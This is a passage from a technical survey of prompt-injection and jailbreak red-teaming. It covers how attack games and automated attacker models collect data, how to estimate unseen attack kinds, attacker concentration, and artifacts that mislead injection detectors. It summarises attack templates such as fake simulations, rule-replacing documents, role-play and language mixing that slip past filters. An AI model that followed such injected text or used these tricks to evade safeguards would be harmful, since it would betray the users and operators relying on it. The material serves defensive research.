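The total amount of data does not explain why adversarial data overtook ordinary data in later rounds. Kaushik and colleagues collected far more examples than the 20-round study, but they spread them over 10,000 passages, with about five questions from each group per passage. After four rounds, the 20-round study already had 220 sentences per paragraph. Perhaps ordinary writers run out of different things to say about a paragraph, and trying to fool a model only helps after that point. Even data from the group attacking a fixed model eventually overtook ordinary data, so making many attempts on the same material may matter as much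 as updating the model.

The training sets also differed. The weakest sets in the randomized study contained only questions that had fooled the model, while the 20-round study kept both questions that had fooled the model and questions that had not.

In the longer study, many rounds of attack improved the model only on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. On other datasets it showed neither gain nor loss, whereas the randomized study found a loss. No experiment described here shows that many rounds of attack produce a model that does better on material the attackers never worked with.

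A scenario in an agent game corresponds to a paragraph. Gray Swan's two large logs cover only 41 and 44 scenarios, with thousands of attempts at each, so they are more like the ten paragraphs than the 10,000 passages. More rounds on the same scenarios should help in those scenarios, but a developer who needs the defense to work elsewhere would do better to change the scenarios between rounds.

### Programs that attack and defend in turn

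Automated training has since made rounds much easier to run. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to write prompt injections. In each training episode, the model can write in one place in an agent's task, such as an email or a web page, and it tests attacks on the defending model before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both models learn from the result, so there are no separate rounds, and each model always faces the other's latest version.

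In a controlled experiment with direct injections, the defender's resistance to attacks it had not trained on rose fairly steadily. The attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to block a method and recovered when the attacker found another. Defenders trained against this learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against an attacker that did not learn, even when that attacker could refine each attempt by querying the defender. This matches the advantage of the updated model in the 20-round study, with the roles reversed.

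Early versions of GPT-Red trained against one defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, led the attacker to search for each one's weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on the others.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much the variety of attacks shrank over 12 rounds of training. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote jailbreaks against a smaller one and was rewarded only for success. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. Tava calculated variety as the average distance between numerical vectors representing the meaning of attacks on the same harmful request. In three separate runs, this distance ended 37% to 39% below its level before training.

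Over the same period, the attacker got much better at beating the original defender. Its first attempt succeeded on at most 4% of the test requests before training and on 58% to 85% after 12 rounds. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used a request framed as fiction or as a hypothetical, but 63% of the successes near the end did.

Part of the measured loss comes from length, because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. The experiment had no run with a fixed defender, so it cannot show whether training the two models together caused the narrowing.

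The crowdworkers in the 20-round study also earned bonuses for success, and their examples became more varied. But that study had more than a hundred crowdworkers, while Tava's attacks all came from one model. In either case, the number of successes is a poor measure of how many different attacks a developer has collected.

### Why successes kept rising in the Arena

The same caution applies to competitions between people. Dziemian and colleagues plotted the total number of successful attacks on each model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena against the number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, which means players succeeded at about the same rate at the end as at the start, even against the most robust models. This shows that even if a model resists the first few thousand attempts, later ones can still succeed.

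A straight-line rise in successes with attempts does not show that players kept finding new kinds of attack, because the competition never retrained its models, so an attack that worked in the first week still worked in the last. Suppose a player finds one template that succeeds 5% of the time and uses it, with small changes, for every later attempt. The player would have about 500 successes after 10,000 attempts and about 1,000 after 20,000, which is a straight line from only one kind of attack.

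Something like this did happen on a smaller scale. The lines for several models steepen for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is where players discovered an effective method and reused it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the steep parts coincide with when players discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. The largest group of near-copies the researchers found contains 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

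A straight line would be more informative if the organizers had retrained the models on each week's attacks, because players would have had to find attacks that still worked after the update. Even then, a new attack could be a small variation on an old one if the training had been too narrow. With or without retraining, the developer has to sort the successful attacks into kinds and count the kinds.

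### Estimating what is still missing

Once the successes are sorted, an old statistical method gives a rough idea of how much the game has missed. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who needed to know how likely the next German naval message was to use a key they had not seen before. Good published the analysis in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

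chance that the next success is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of successes.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 successful attacks, 60 kinds of attack appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success is a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%, so a developer could expect about 17 more successes before the next new kind. At the Arena's overall rate of 3.2 successes per 100 chats, that would take about 520 more chats.

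This works because each success can be compared with the other 999 in the log. Sixty of the 1,000 successes have no other of the same kind, so 6% were new relative to the rest.

If a kind makes up a share p of all successes, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n successes is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the kind is missing from the first n successes and then turns up next is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which differs only by a factor of 1 − p, almost 1 for a rare kind. Adding these up over all kinds gives the estimate, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

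The Fuzzing Book checks the formula on 2,000 simulated messages. In those messages, 802 keys appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

The 6% doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how harmful they are. It could reflect one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones. It also depends heavily on what the developer counts as a kind. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attacks in the Arena into nearly 1,000 clusters and then reduced these to 27 strategies. If each strategy were a kind, probably none would appear just once among the 8,648 successes, and the estimate would be zero. If every distinct wording were its own kind, the estimate would be close to 100%. A useful definition is somewhere between these, and the developer can test one by training a defense on some examples of a kind.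 If the defense doesn't usually stop the rest, the category is too broad.

Attacks can also carry several labels, and attempts in the Arena used four strategies on average. Counting each label separately then estimates the expected number of new labels in the next successful attack, which is at least as large as the chance that the attack has any new labels. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction for software tests, which usually run many pieces of code at once. Giving each attack a single label avoids the problem.

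### How copying and adaptation distort the estimate

The formula assumes that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Players in an attack game violate both assumptions.

Players reuse their own attacks and copy each other's. Suppose that, for 40 of the 60 kinds of attack seen once, the player who found the attack rewords it and succeeds again. The log now has 1,040 successes and only 20 kinds seen once, so the estimate falls from 6% to 1.9%, although nobody has tried a new kind of attack.

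Players also learn which methods work, and after each update to the model they give up those that have stopped working. A kind of attack that was rare in one round can become the most common in the next, so an estimate made before an update is of little use for predicting the attacks that follow it.

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) shows that if the inputs are independent and no bug has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. But many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that led somewhere new and build further inputs from them, as players do with promising attacks. For these fuzzers, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators put the remaining risk far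 too low. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search adapts, and an engineer who trusts the estimate might need a campaign many times longer to reach the safety level it indicated. In an attack game, too, a low estimate should not count as proof that little risk remains.

A developer can correct for some of the copying by counting each player only once for each kind of attack. Suppose this reduces the 1,000 hypothetical successes to 300, and 75 kinds have only one player each. The estimate then rises from 6% to 75/300, or 25%. This method still doesn't correct for copying between players, who may share attacks outside the game.

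The estimate is also worth calculating separately for different groups of players, because an organizer could compare the groups to decide whom to invite to another round. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) similarly uses it to choose which of several sources to ask next, based on how likely each is to supply something new.

### A stopping rule

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider a stopping rule for fuzzing that ends a campaign when it finds fewer than, for example, ten new branches of the program's code in 15 minutes. A rule for attack games can work the same way, but it also has to check whether the new attacks improve the defense. The version below is a judgment based on the evidence above, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

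1. After each round, sort the successes into kinds, counting each player once per kind. Calculate the share that belongs to kinds absent from all earlier rounds.
2. Train the defense with and without the latest round's data. Compare the two versions on attacks from scenarios that are not in the training data, and on harmless inputs.
3. Continue until two rounds in a row bring few new kinds and no clear improvement in the second test.
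4. Then run one more round with new scenarios and new players. If it brings many new kinds, resume collecting there.

The share in the first step is better evidence than the Good–Turing estimate because it directly counts what happened after the update. The estimate is still a useful forecast. If it predicted that 6% of attacks would be of new kinds and the next round brought 20%, players are copying or adapting too much for the formula to be reliable in that game.

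What counts as "few" depends on the price of finding a new kind of attack. The Arena paid $40,000 in prizes for 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 each. If 6% of successes were of a new kind, each new kind would cost about $77 in prize money; at 1%, it would cost about $460. These figures leave out staff and computing. The price also rises as the model improves. Players needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

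The rule requires two rounds in a row because single measurements vary a lot. In one of Tava's runs, variety was down to 66% of its starting level after 16 updates to the attacker, rose to 83% two updates later, and then fell again. A developer also shouldn't stop early just because ordinary data is doing better than adversarial data. In the 20-round study, that would have meant stopping after four rounds, before the adversarial data had shown its advantage.

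The two tests can give conflicting results. If new kinds of attack keep arriving but the defense does not improve, the problem is more likely to be in how the defense is trained than in how attacks are collected, and another round will not fix it. If few new kinds arrive but the old ones still succeed, the developer already has the relevant attacks and should change the training method or limit what the agent can do.

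The fourth step is there because putting messages in context, as Dinan and colleagues did in their last round, undid much of the apparent progress. For an agent, the equivalent change might be a new tool or a new place where strangers can write.

The budget should also cover a final round used only for testing. Each retraining produces a model that nobody has attacked yet, and the success rate from the previous round was measured on the model before it. Developers who use automated attackers need a similar check. On a copy of the Arena's scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, OpenAI's most robust model at the time. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks during the test, but an attacker that had also trained against GPT-5.6 would have been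 a harder test.

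## How many attackers, and how different from one another

Another round of attacks adds little if the same few people write most of it. Organizers usually report how many people took part, but that number doesn't show whether a few of them did most of the work.

### A few people write most of the log

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 participants produced about 88% of the chats. They averaged roughly 4,800 chats each, and the other 414 averaged about 80. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 had similar shares of submissions and successful attacks, although they may not be the same 50 people in each count.

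Individual attackers mattered even more for the attacks that worked across several scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-copies and found five groups that covered at least three scenarios each.

| What the template does | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
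| Imitates a formal document that replaces the agent's rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses lines and emojis to make a list of rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invents behavior modes that decide how the agent reads its rules | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless text, such as a job application, then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four people wrote the first four groups, and one of them wrote 63 of the 117 attacks in the table. Without that player, the log might have no version of the template that worked in half the scenarios.

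The search method exaggerates this somewhat. People tend to reuse their own wording, so a search for near-copies will mostly find groups with a single author. It will miss a second player who had the same idea but worded it differently. Some players probably did, since 9,263 attempts in the Arena used a game, a simulation or fiction.

A small share of attackers can write most of the attacks outside competitions too. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project without prizes in which Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to make its chat models say harmful things. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

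Some workers were also far more effective than others, even after the researchers adjusted for the model under attack, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the website that had supplied the worker. A separate model scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness from the most harmful reply in each conversation.

The paper's main comparisons between models held up after the researchers controlled for who had attacked. The differences between attackers matter more for training. After every turn, workers picked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic trained the scoring model on those choices and then used it to build safer chat models, so the judgment of a few dozen people probably had a large influence on the defense.

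*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of one person producing much of the data. Players of this game looked for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Eighty-eight people submitted about 1,500 pairs of prompts and images, but one enthusiast submitted about 37% of the pairs and wrote nearly 60% of all the prompts tried.

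### Counting attackers by their shares

A better measure than the headcount is the effective number of attackers:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where s₁ is the first person's share of the log, s₂ the second person's, and so on. If everyone contributes equally, the effective number is just the number of people. The more uneven the shares, the lower it gets.

If 10 people each supply 8% of a log and another 90 split the remaining 20% equally, the squared shares of the first 10 add up to 10 × 0.08² = 0.064. The other 90 have about 0.22% each, and their squared shares add 0.0004. Dividing 1 by the total, 0.0644, gives about 15.5, so the 100 contributors are equivalent to 15 or 16 people contributing equally.

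The sum of squares is also the chance that two attempts, each drawn at random from the log, come from the same person. Here it is 6.4%, the same as in a log with about 15.5 equal contributors.

Papers rarely report everyone's share, but even a partial figure gives an upper limit. The limits below assume equal shares within each group, such as the top 50 and everyone else. Any inequality within a group would make the actual number lower.

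| Log | Contributors | Known concentration | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, chats | 464 | 50 people made 88% | 64 |
| Ganguli and colleagues, attacks | 324 | 50 people made 80% | 77 |
| Adversarial Nibbler, submissions | 88 | One person made 37% | 7 |

Someone with the log can calculate the real value, and should do so separately for attempts and successes, because a player can account for most of one but not the other.

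Capping the number of attempts per person raises the effective number quickly but discards data. If the log in the example has 10,000 attempts, each of the ten heavy contributors made 800. Keeping only 100 from each raises the effective number from 15.5 to about 62 but removes 7,000 attempts. Giving the heavy contributors' attempts less weight in training has much the same effect on the balance without deleting anything.

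The measure mostly reflects the heavy contributors. In the example, the ten heavy contributors would count as ten on their own, and the other 90 people together add only 5.5. Yet one of those 90 may have written the only example of some kind of attack. A low effective number is therefore a reason to keep the light contributors and look harder at them.

### When a model learns the writer

Uneven shares would matter less if all the contributors wrote alike. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the effect of differences between writers. They used BERT and three datasets written by crowdworkers: OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which are multiple-choice, and MNLI, which is for natural language inference.

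They first gave the model the writer's identity along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that could have been chance. Who wrote a question should have no bearing on its answer, so writers must have had habits that helped the model predict the answers.

Geva and colleagues trained a model to identify the five most prolific writers in each dataset from the text alone, and it often succeeded. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.76 and 0.91 for each of the five. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for a writer who had produced 24% of the questions. It did worse on MNLI, scoring below 0.5.

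The researchers then ran the test closest to the problem of a new attacker. In each dataset, they picked five small groups of contributors who had written few examples, removed one group at a time from the training data and tested the model on that group's examples. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy on a random test set of the same size. The table also gives an upper limit on the effective number of writers, calculated from the shares of the top five.

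| Dataset | Writers | Effective number, at most | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 12 | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 10 | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 67 | −5 to +3 points |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent loss. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between repeated runs that they establish little on their own.

A drop in accuracy could also mean that the unseen writers wrote harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were simply harder, this should have had little effect on accuracy. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five prolific writers, but on MNLI it barely changed.

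Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI did better because its examples were spread more evenly among its writers and because it had far more of them, over 400,000 against 5,457 for OpenBookQA. Three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. Still, a log like Nibbler's, with an effective number of at most 7, looks more like OpenBookQA than MNLI.

If one player in an attack log starts thousands of attacks with the same invented header, a detector can do well on that player's attacks by learning to recognize the header. It may then miss the same trick from someone who leaves the header out, so some players should appear only in the test data.

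### Who takes part

Most research teams know little about their attackers. Of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers, 115 completed a demographic survey. About four fifths of the respondents were White, about two thirds had a degree and none were under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people with different backgrounds attacked differently.

Quaye and colleagues had only website statistics, from which they estimate that 57% of Nibbler's participants were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America. Eleven people in Africa visited the page that explained the game, but none visited the page for writing prompts. The skew toward North America is unsurprising, because the organizers aimed their publicity at academics and held hackathons at several colleges, including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon.

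Attackers' experience can be as unevenly distributed as their locations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes detectors for jailbreaks, reports that most of the people invited to attack them had experience with jailbreaking, and some hunted for security flaws full-time. Inviting experienced people is a sensible way to find strong attackers, but those who learned from the same websites may know the same tricks. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of people who do this work, lists gender, age and personal relationships among the influences on who takes part inside companies and who gets which task.

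Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, deliberately recruited elsewhere, working with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. More than 500 students used an interface modeled on Nibbler's to submit 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image. Only 83 prompts also appeared in Nibbler's data. Each region's prompts included 25 to 55 languages, compared with 21 in Nibbler.

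The students' prompts looked less varied on one measure, since about 58% mentioned something specific to a culture, compared with 74% of Nibbler's. But Nibbler's references leaned heavily toward art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life. Quaye and colleagues' list of the words most closely tied to sexual images is largely artists' names and art terms, which looks like the habit of one or a few prolific players.

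The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recruiting different people. The students also attended workshops, received regular feedback and were paid, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on local culture.

### New people do not always bring new methods

Much of the variety in the students' data is in the subjects of the prompts. A prompt about a Ghanaian dish and one about an American dish can use the same method. Differences in subject matter a great deal for image generators, because a picture may be offensive in one place and harmless in another. For an agent that reads email, a new subject matters less than a new way of getting it to follow a stranger's instructions.

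In one test, mixing languages mostly changed which prompts text filters caught, rather than how many. Rastogi and colleagues ran two filters on prompts that mixed English with another language and on English translations of the same prompts. ShieldGemma passed the mixed-language versions of 39% of the prompts it flagged in English, and Perspective API passed 25%. But both filters also flagged some mixed-language prompts whose translations they passed, so the overall rates were similar. Perspective flagged 20.9% of the translations and 20.6% of the originals, while ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% and 4.9%. Mixing languages still helps an attacker who can try both versions, because a filter may flag one and pass the other.

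The Arena's log contains very little evidence on multilingual attacks. Only 1,550 of its roughly 272,000 attempts are labeled as using multilingual text, and 1.9% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The method may be weak, or few players may have known another language well enough to use it properly. A developer whose agent reads Hausa or Hindi email would need to collect more evidence.

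Experts can find a method of attack that a large crowd misses. While Anthropic's crowdworkers were writing their 38,961 attacks, its own staff also tried informally to break the models. They found that the model would produce harmful text when asked to play a malicious character, a kind of attack absent from the crowd's data. Role-play is now among the most familiar jailbreak tactics. The crowd also never tried to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Ganguli and colleagues think that inviting more specialists, or mentioning code in the instructions, might have changed that.

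In other cases, many people share one method. Nine players contributed to the Arena template that starts with harmless text. They may have copied one another, or they may all have known the technique already.

A developer should therefore calculate the effective number twice, once using each person's share of the attacks and once using each method's share. The Arena's five widely working templates have an effective number of about 2.8 when weighted by the number of attacks, because more than half of the attacks use the first template.

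Success rates also mix the two kinds of concentration. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a player may use the same strategy in many attempts, which biases the strategy's overall rate. They didn't adjust the data because they saw no clear way to correct for this. Most of the 27 strategies succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time, so a few skilled players who favored one strategy could easily have changed its rank. Calculating a strategy's success rate for each player, then averaging over players, would show whether it works for more than the players who use it most.

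### What the rules reward

Attackers repeat whatever earns them money or points. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers received a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused a template that asked for an insult about a group, changing the group each time. Prizes for successful attacks encourage the same repetition in agent games, where a template that works in 21 scenarios can earn credit 21 times. This is acceptable if the aim is to learn what a determined attacker would do, but it makes the training data repetitive.

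Nibbler's organizers tried to reward variety. A submission earned up to one point, depending on how many of five raters judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organizers then multiplied each player's total by a "creativity score". The largest bonus in that score, 0.5, went to players who submitted few near-duplicates. Players earned smaller bonuses for covering a range of methods, harms, targets and meanings.

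This design probably rewarded volume more than variety. The bonuses add up to 0.85, so if the organizers added them to a base of 1, as seems likely, perfect variety could raise a player's score by only 85%, while submitting ten times as many equally good prompts would multiply it by ten. The organizers also measured variety only within each player's own prompts, so two players with the same idea could both collect the full bonus. A prize for novelty should compare each attack with every attack already in the log, and should probably pay only for the first few examples of a kind.

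The choice of judges can also narrow the range of attacks. Nibbler's players labeled 407 images as stereotypes or bias, but three or more raters agreed on that label for only 3 images. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background explains much of the disagreement. Players have little reason to keep looking for harms that the raters do not recognize. Agent games mostly avoid this problem when a program checks whether the harmful action happened.

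It is less clear whether organizers should let players see each other's attacks, since examples help beginners but also encourage copying. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreaks for African languages, kept its Nigerian writers from seeing an earlier benchmark so that they would not imitate its style. Rastogi and colleagues instead sent the students' supervisors unusually novel prompts each month as examples to follow, and unusually repetitive ones as examples to avoid. Neither project tested its choice against the alternative. A reasonable compromise would be to tell players which kinds of attack no longer earn prizes, without showing them the attacks themselves.

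The evidence for the other remedies is also thin:

- **Caps.** Quaye and colleagues used one only after the game. They kept a random 147 of the top contributor's submissions for their analysis and repeated the draw ten times. This raises the upper limit on Nibbler's effective number from 7 to about 38, but it can't show how players would behave if they knew about a cap.
- **Prizes for novelty.** Nibbler used its creativity score for everyone, so there is no group without it to compare. One person still submitted 37% of the data.
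- **Recruiting outside the usual community.** The comparison between Nibbler and the student project is the best evidence available, with the confounders described above.

*The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) listed incentives for creative attackers among its under-explored themes, and they still seem under-explored. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI models. The incentives they recorded ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help AI safety, but their experiment varied only the instructions.

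That experiment used a language model as the attacker, with 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real projects, including Gray Swan's. Instructions with examples were associated with higher attack success, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower success. Naming either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm worked better than naming something in between. These findings are useful because an organizer can easily change the instructions. However, examples could raise attack success while making the attacks less varied, and people may not respond to instructions as a model does.

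An organizer could test prize rules by randomly assigning players to them, as Kaushik and colleagues did to test question writing. One group might earn a prize for every break, and the other only for kinds of attack not already in the log. The organizer would then compare how many kinds of attack each group found for the same prize money, and how many people found them. Players talk to each other, so the groups would need separate scenarios of similar difficulty, or at least separate chat channels.

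## Accidental cues in the log and how to split the data

A detector that recognizes one player's favorite header has learned an artifact, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but not elsewhere. Artifacts also come from the rules of a game and from the way a developer combines the log with harmless text.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

The classic case comes from natural language inference. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A model receives the caption with one of these sentences and has to decide which of the three kinds it is. Without the caption, it should do no better than chance.

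Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentence alone, treated as a collection of words and word pairs. It predicted the right label 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% of the time on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

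The workers apparently found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. They often made a sentence false by adding a negation, and made it possible but not certain by adding a reason or purpose. For true sentences they used vaguer words, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of a true sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong cues. The word "cat" predicted a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

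Gururangan and colleagues then split the test data by whether this classifier had been right. They tested three full models, which also saw the captions. The best one scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the sentences the classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the sentences it got wrong may be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of artifacts exactly.

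Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If a developer deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes evidence that a sentence isn't false. Similarly, deleting every logged attack that contains "ignore" would teach a detector to treat the word as a sign of safety. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cue across the labels instead. For a detector, that means adding harmless text that contains "ignore".

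### Cues that a game creates

An attack game gives every player the same target, so details of that target recur in the log. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) shows that HackAPrompt players had to make the model print one exact phrase, and that each level wrapped every player's text in the same task prompt. Players usually had to name the phrase, so a detector could catch many of these attacks by searching for it. In three of the four levels of LLMail-Inject, a winning email had to make the assistant send the same one-word message to the same address. The user's request to the assistant was also fixed for each level.

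*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) replaced the HackAPrompt cue phrase with random strings of four to eight letters and digits. This prevents a classifier from memorizing the phrase, but random strings are also rare in ordinary text and may become the new cue unless the harmless examples contain them too.

Games in which attackers try to steal a secret can leave a similar accidental cue. Two examples are Lakera's password game Gandalf and the related Mosscap, whose published log contains 224,000 attempts. In the benchmark described below, every example from either game begins with the same system prompt about the same password. A classifier that sees the whole conversation can recognize this prompt without learning anything about the attack that follows.

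A detector built for attacks with one goal can miss attacks with another, even after a developer has removed exact wording as a cue. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested DataSentinel, a detector built to catch text that hijacks a model's task, on attempts to make applications reveal their hidden instructions. DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of them. Many such attempts are plain requests for information that don't look like hijacking.

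The largest accidental cue may be the source of the text. The harmless examples mostly come from outside the log, so any difference between the two collections, including length, formatting, date and topic, predicts the label.

### When harmless text looks like an attack

Stock attack wording is the best-studied cue. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term "over-defense" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. For example, a detector might flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. The final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also renames the detector PIGuard.

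The NotInject test set measures over-defense, which is when a detector flags harmless text as an attack. It is built around trigger words, which rank much higher by frequency in attack datasets than in harmless ones. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences using these words, and people checked the result. The set has 339 sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words.

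The table converts the paper's accuracy figures into false-positive rates.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard and Deepset catch nearly every attack, but they also flag most ordinary text, so trigger words are not their only problem. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, which flags harmless text about three times as often when the text contains them.

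To remedy this, Li and Liu first train a detector normally, then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags is a cue it has learned. They have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, add the sentences to the training data, and retrain from scratch. This cut the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

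The same model wrote both the corrective sentences and the NotInject sentences, apparently from the same instructions, so the improvement on NotInject probably overstates the improvement to expect on real text. But the rate on other harmless text also fell, from 18.6% to 14.3%, which suggests some of the improvement is real.

In an earlier step of their experiment, they added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in their data, such as spreadsheets and log files. These attacks made up under 1% of the training examples, yet they raised the share of NotInject sentences wrongly flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%.

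Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the effect of trigger words by removing them from the 113 NotInject sentences that had three each. The share of these sentences that ProtectAI v2 flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, and Deepset's hardly changed. The paper's main claim is that trigger words raise false refusals by up to 50%, but this figure comes from comparing the original sentences with different harmless text. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of that text, about 49 points below its rate on the original sentences. Removing the trigger words lowered its rate by only about 11 points, so most of the difference must have some other cause.

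The two papers also report inconsistent results for LakeraGuard. Li and Liu's overall rate of 12.4% means it flagged 42 of the 339 sentences, but the other paper's rate of 58.5% on the three-word subset would mean it flagged 66 in that subset alone. Perhaps Lakera changed the product between the tests.

Position can also be a cue, because training examples often place the attack after the legitimate instructions, and a model can learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack. Li and colleagues gave models two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second.

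### Holding out a whole dataset

These tests check for one suspected cue at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much all such cues inflate a detector's score, including ones nobody has thought of. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless questions and emails. Merging the small Gandalf set into Mosscap left six datasets with only attacks, five with only harmless text and six with both.

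His detectors are linear classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers in its last layer at the end of the user's message. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the prompt is more likely to be an attack.

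Fomin compared scores using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

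In ordinary cross-validation, he split the pooled data at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. He then tested on each dataset after training on all the others, and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the detector ranked a harmless prompt above an attack about 0.4% of the time in the random test and 8.8% of the time when the dataset was new. Three other language models showed the same pattern, with AUC falling by 0.08 to 0.165.

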